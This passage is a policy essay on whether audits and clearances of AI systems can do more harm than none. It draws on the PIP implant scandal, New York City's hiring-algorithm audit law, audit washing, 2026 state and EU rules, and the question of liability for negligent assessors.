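The formula assumes that the number of dangerous systems stays the same. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* suggests that developers who expect an audit may become more cautious, and that simply having auditors may improve safety slightly. If these effects reduced the number of dangerous systems from ten to eight, an assessor who caught 40% of them would let 4.8 through even if users stopped checking, slightly fewer than the five that get through with no assessor.

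The plants in Gujarat polluted less under honest audits, but evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the case in 2019 and attributed the apparent improvement to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison.

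Assessment could also lead developers to do less safety work themselves because they expect auditors to catch any problems, as Apollo Research warns. If the number of dangerous systems rose from ten to 12, the same assessor would let 7.2 through. Apollo is an assessor, so it has an interest in concluding that the problems with assessment are manageable, but it lists them fairly openly.

The formula also treats a system that the assessor catches as harmless, but the developer may release it anyway, since assessors of frontier models usually can't stop a release. And a clearance can increase the number of people who use a system, so six dangerous systems with a million users each could do more harm than eight with a thousand each.

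The harm from a misleading clearance also depends on whose precautions it weakens. A company that uses AI agents might let an agent read its files but not delete them, and have staff approve every payment. If a clearance persuades the company to drop these precautions, a missed fault could be expensive. Ordinary customers have few comparable precautions against biological weapons, and most of the potential victims aren't customers. For those weapons, the danger is that a regulator or the developer relaxes its precautions. I therefore find the argument that a misleading clearance is worse than none more convincing for workplace agents than for weapons-related risks, unless a clearance leads officials to stop checking for those risks.

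### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. Around 300,000 women in about 65 countries received them.

According to the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. It never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to investigators that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before inspections. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture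 as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. The certifier's liability took much longer to settle:

| Year | Court | Outcome for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to distributors and patients |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | Not liable |
| 2017 | European Court of Justice | No general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but a duty to act on signs of trouble |
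| 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to the patient who had sued |
| 2018 | French Court of Cassation | 2015 ruling overturned and the case sent to Paris |
| 2021 | Paris court of appeal | Negligent |

People clearly acted on this clearance, because surgeons could not have bought the implants without it. There is less evidence that anyone became less careful because of it. Patients had no way to test the gel, and surgeons kept reporting ruptures, which eventually exposed the fraud. With *u* close to zero, the formula implies that a useless certifier leaves patients about as badly off as no certifier.

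That comparison is with a market where anyone can sell an implant unchecked. European law banned the sale of uncertified implants, so PIP could not legally have sold its implants in Europe if TÜV Rheinland had refused the certificate. When the law requires clearance before sale, a false clearance can be much worse than none, even if every user stays as careful as before. The law does not require such clearance for most frontier models today.

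### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows employers to use certain software that screens job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 30 of 100 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, and it doesn't require the auditor to check whether the software picks good employees. A published audit therefore doesn't prove that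 a tool is fair.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover only software that largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

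The New York State Comptroller published a report on enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants rarely know what software rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain.

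An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. If the city notices that an employer has broken its law, the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Each further day of use can be fined up to $1,500, which could total more than half a million dollars over a year.

Local Law 144 therefore provides little evidence for the argument that false clearances do more harm than good. Too few audits have been published for many applicants or employers to have relied on them. The law may have made some people assume that the city was checking hiring software, but the studies didn't measure that. They do show that a legal duty to get an audit can fail before anyone asks whether the audits are accurate.

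### The charge of audit washing

"Audit washing" means using a weak or irrelevant audit to make a product look safer or fairer than the evidence supports. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term, modelled on "greenwashing", in a 2022 paper to warn that poorly defined AI audits could give false assurance. Apollo Research calls the same practice "safety-washing" and describes developers using audits as cover.

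HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the audit covered only one use of the software, hiring early-career candidates, and relied largely on documents and interviews. The audit may have been good within those limits, but Engler objected that HireVue's publicity suggested a broader one.

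Readers can honestly mistake a clearance as covering more than it does. This is audit washing only if the company encourages the mistake or knowingly profits from it. The easiest way to check for audit washing is to compare the company's public claims with the audit's stated scope. A company that quotes a narrow audit accurately isn't audit washing, even if the result helps it sell the product.

Audit washing makes a harmful outcome more likely because it lowers *v* without raising *d*. In the example of ten systems, an assessor who catches 40% does some good if users stay half as careful as before, but does harm if advertising persuades them to stop checking. Apollo expects auditors' careful wording and better tests to reduce the problem, and suggests that licensing might discourage lax auditors. Careful wording seems unlikely to be enough on its own, because the developer usually writes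 the press release.

### What a pass is worth under the new rules

Lawmakers can make a misleading clearance more harmful by giving it legal weight. The table compares five sets of rules, two of them voluntary. Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 all became law in 2026.

| Rules | Who must be assessed | Independence required | Effect of a pass on liability | Penalty for a negligent assessor |
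|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No financial interest in either direction, apart from the fee | No protection reported | None reported |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | No dependence on the client or control by it | A court may consider the audit | Possible loss of state designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | No relationship likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work | None | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
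| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Qualified, independent external evaluators | Helps to show compliance but does not prove it | None in the code |
| White House Accord | Six companies that volunteered | An external auditor | None | None |

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way but the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models, and its fee can't depend on the result (Morrison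 Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Developers must also give auditors reasonably necessary access (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, including its requirements for a published safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could presumably follow it and pass, so a clean report won't show that its models are safe. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Injured people can't sue under the act itself, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a good-faith exception to the act's ban on misleading statements.

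Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the bill would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Critics can reasonably reply that the first audits are more than a year away and few organisations are qualified to do them.

California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but nobody has to hire one. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Depending on the result, the developer could cite the audit as evidence of care or the victim could cite it as evidence of negligence.

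An early draft of the bill would have given certification much more weight by creating a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An injured person would then have had to prove otherwise. The draft would also have had the certifying bodies audit their own independence from industry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

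The draft's legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for assessment, but it would also have reduced their reason to prevent harm the assessor missed. Suppose a certified system has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, and victims would normally win 60% of the resulting cases. The developer would expect to pay $1.2 million a year. A safety measure that costs $500,000 and halves the risk would save it $600,000, so it is worth buying. If the protection cut the victims' chance of winning to 20%, the same measure would save only $200,000, and a developer that cared only about money would skip it. Lawmakers were therefore right to drop the protection, at least until someone can show that certification catches most dangers.

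SB 813's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, argued that AI needs more oversight as the public learns about its possible risks to humanity, CIO Dive reported.

Under California's AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law, starting in January 2029. Their reports must describe anything within the agreed scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This would make readers less likely to read too much into a report, but the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, though Illinois does require publication.

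Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would also have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but the final version dropped that ban, which leaves a familiar conflict of interest mostly unaddressed. The final version does bar people from auditing work they were responsible for as employees of the client in the previous 12 months.

At a hearing in July 2025, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose reports let businesses trust each other. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and predicted that a register would encourage questionable audits. The Business Software Alliance (2025) also opposed the bill.

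The Chamber had a point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on the subject, and AB 1405 directs auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A register without standards could make a weak auditor look official, although the state must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. But even with imperfect standards, the register lets people report misconduct and gives the state a way to remove bad auditors.

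The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but so few are available that developers might use it often.

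Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but the code states that doing so isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A voluntary code can't change national laws on compensation. The European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

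**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An advantage is that companies can act on it immediately, while Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. But people who hear that frontier developers now have auditors may assume that somebody can punish a developer for ignoring them.

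### Making a negligent assessor pay

Losing a registration is a fairly mild punishment for an assessor whose carelessness led to deaths. None of these rules gives victims a right to sue the assessor, so victims would have to rely on ordinary law, which varies widely. In California alone, two well-known cases support different conclusions.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal of approval. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the seal implied that someone independent had examined the product. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court limited the claims of investors who lost money relying on a company's audited accounts. It held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, and that outsiders can sue for negligent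 misrepresentation only if the auditor meant to influence them.

An AI assessor that publishes reports for the public looks more like the magazine, and one that writes privately for a developer looks more like the accountant. A person with a physical injury may also have a better chance in court than an investor who has lost money. But no court seems to have decided such a case involving an assessor of frontier AI, and judging by the PIP litigation, the first could take years.

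Supporters of liability argue that it would give assessors a reason to be careful even when their clients prefer leniency. But the possible damages could far exceed an assessor's fee. If an assessor earns $1 million from a job and has a 1% chance of negligently missing a danger that causes $500 million of harm, its expected liability is $5 million. No sensible assessor would accept those terms, and those that stayed in business might hedge their reports so heavily that they were useless.

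Capping the assessor's liability at ten times its fee would reduce the expected cost in this example to $100,000. An insurer might agree to cover the capped liability, which would still be enough to make carelessness expensive. The cap shouldn't apply to an assessor that lied or knowingly ignored evidence. Victims would need another source of compensation for the remaining $490 million, so the developer should stay fully liable for harm it negligently caused, whether or not it passed the assessment.
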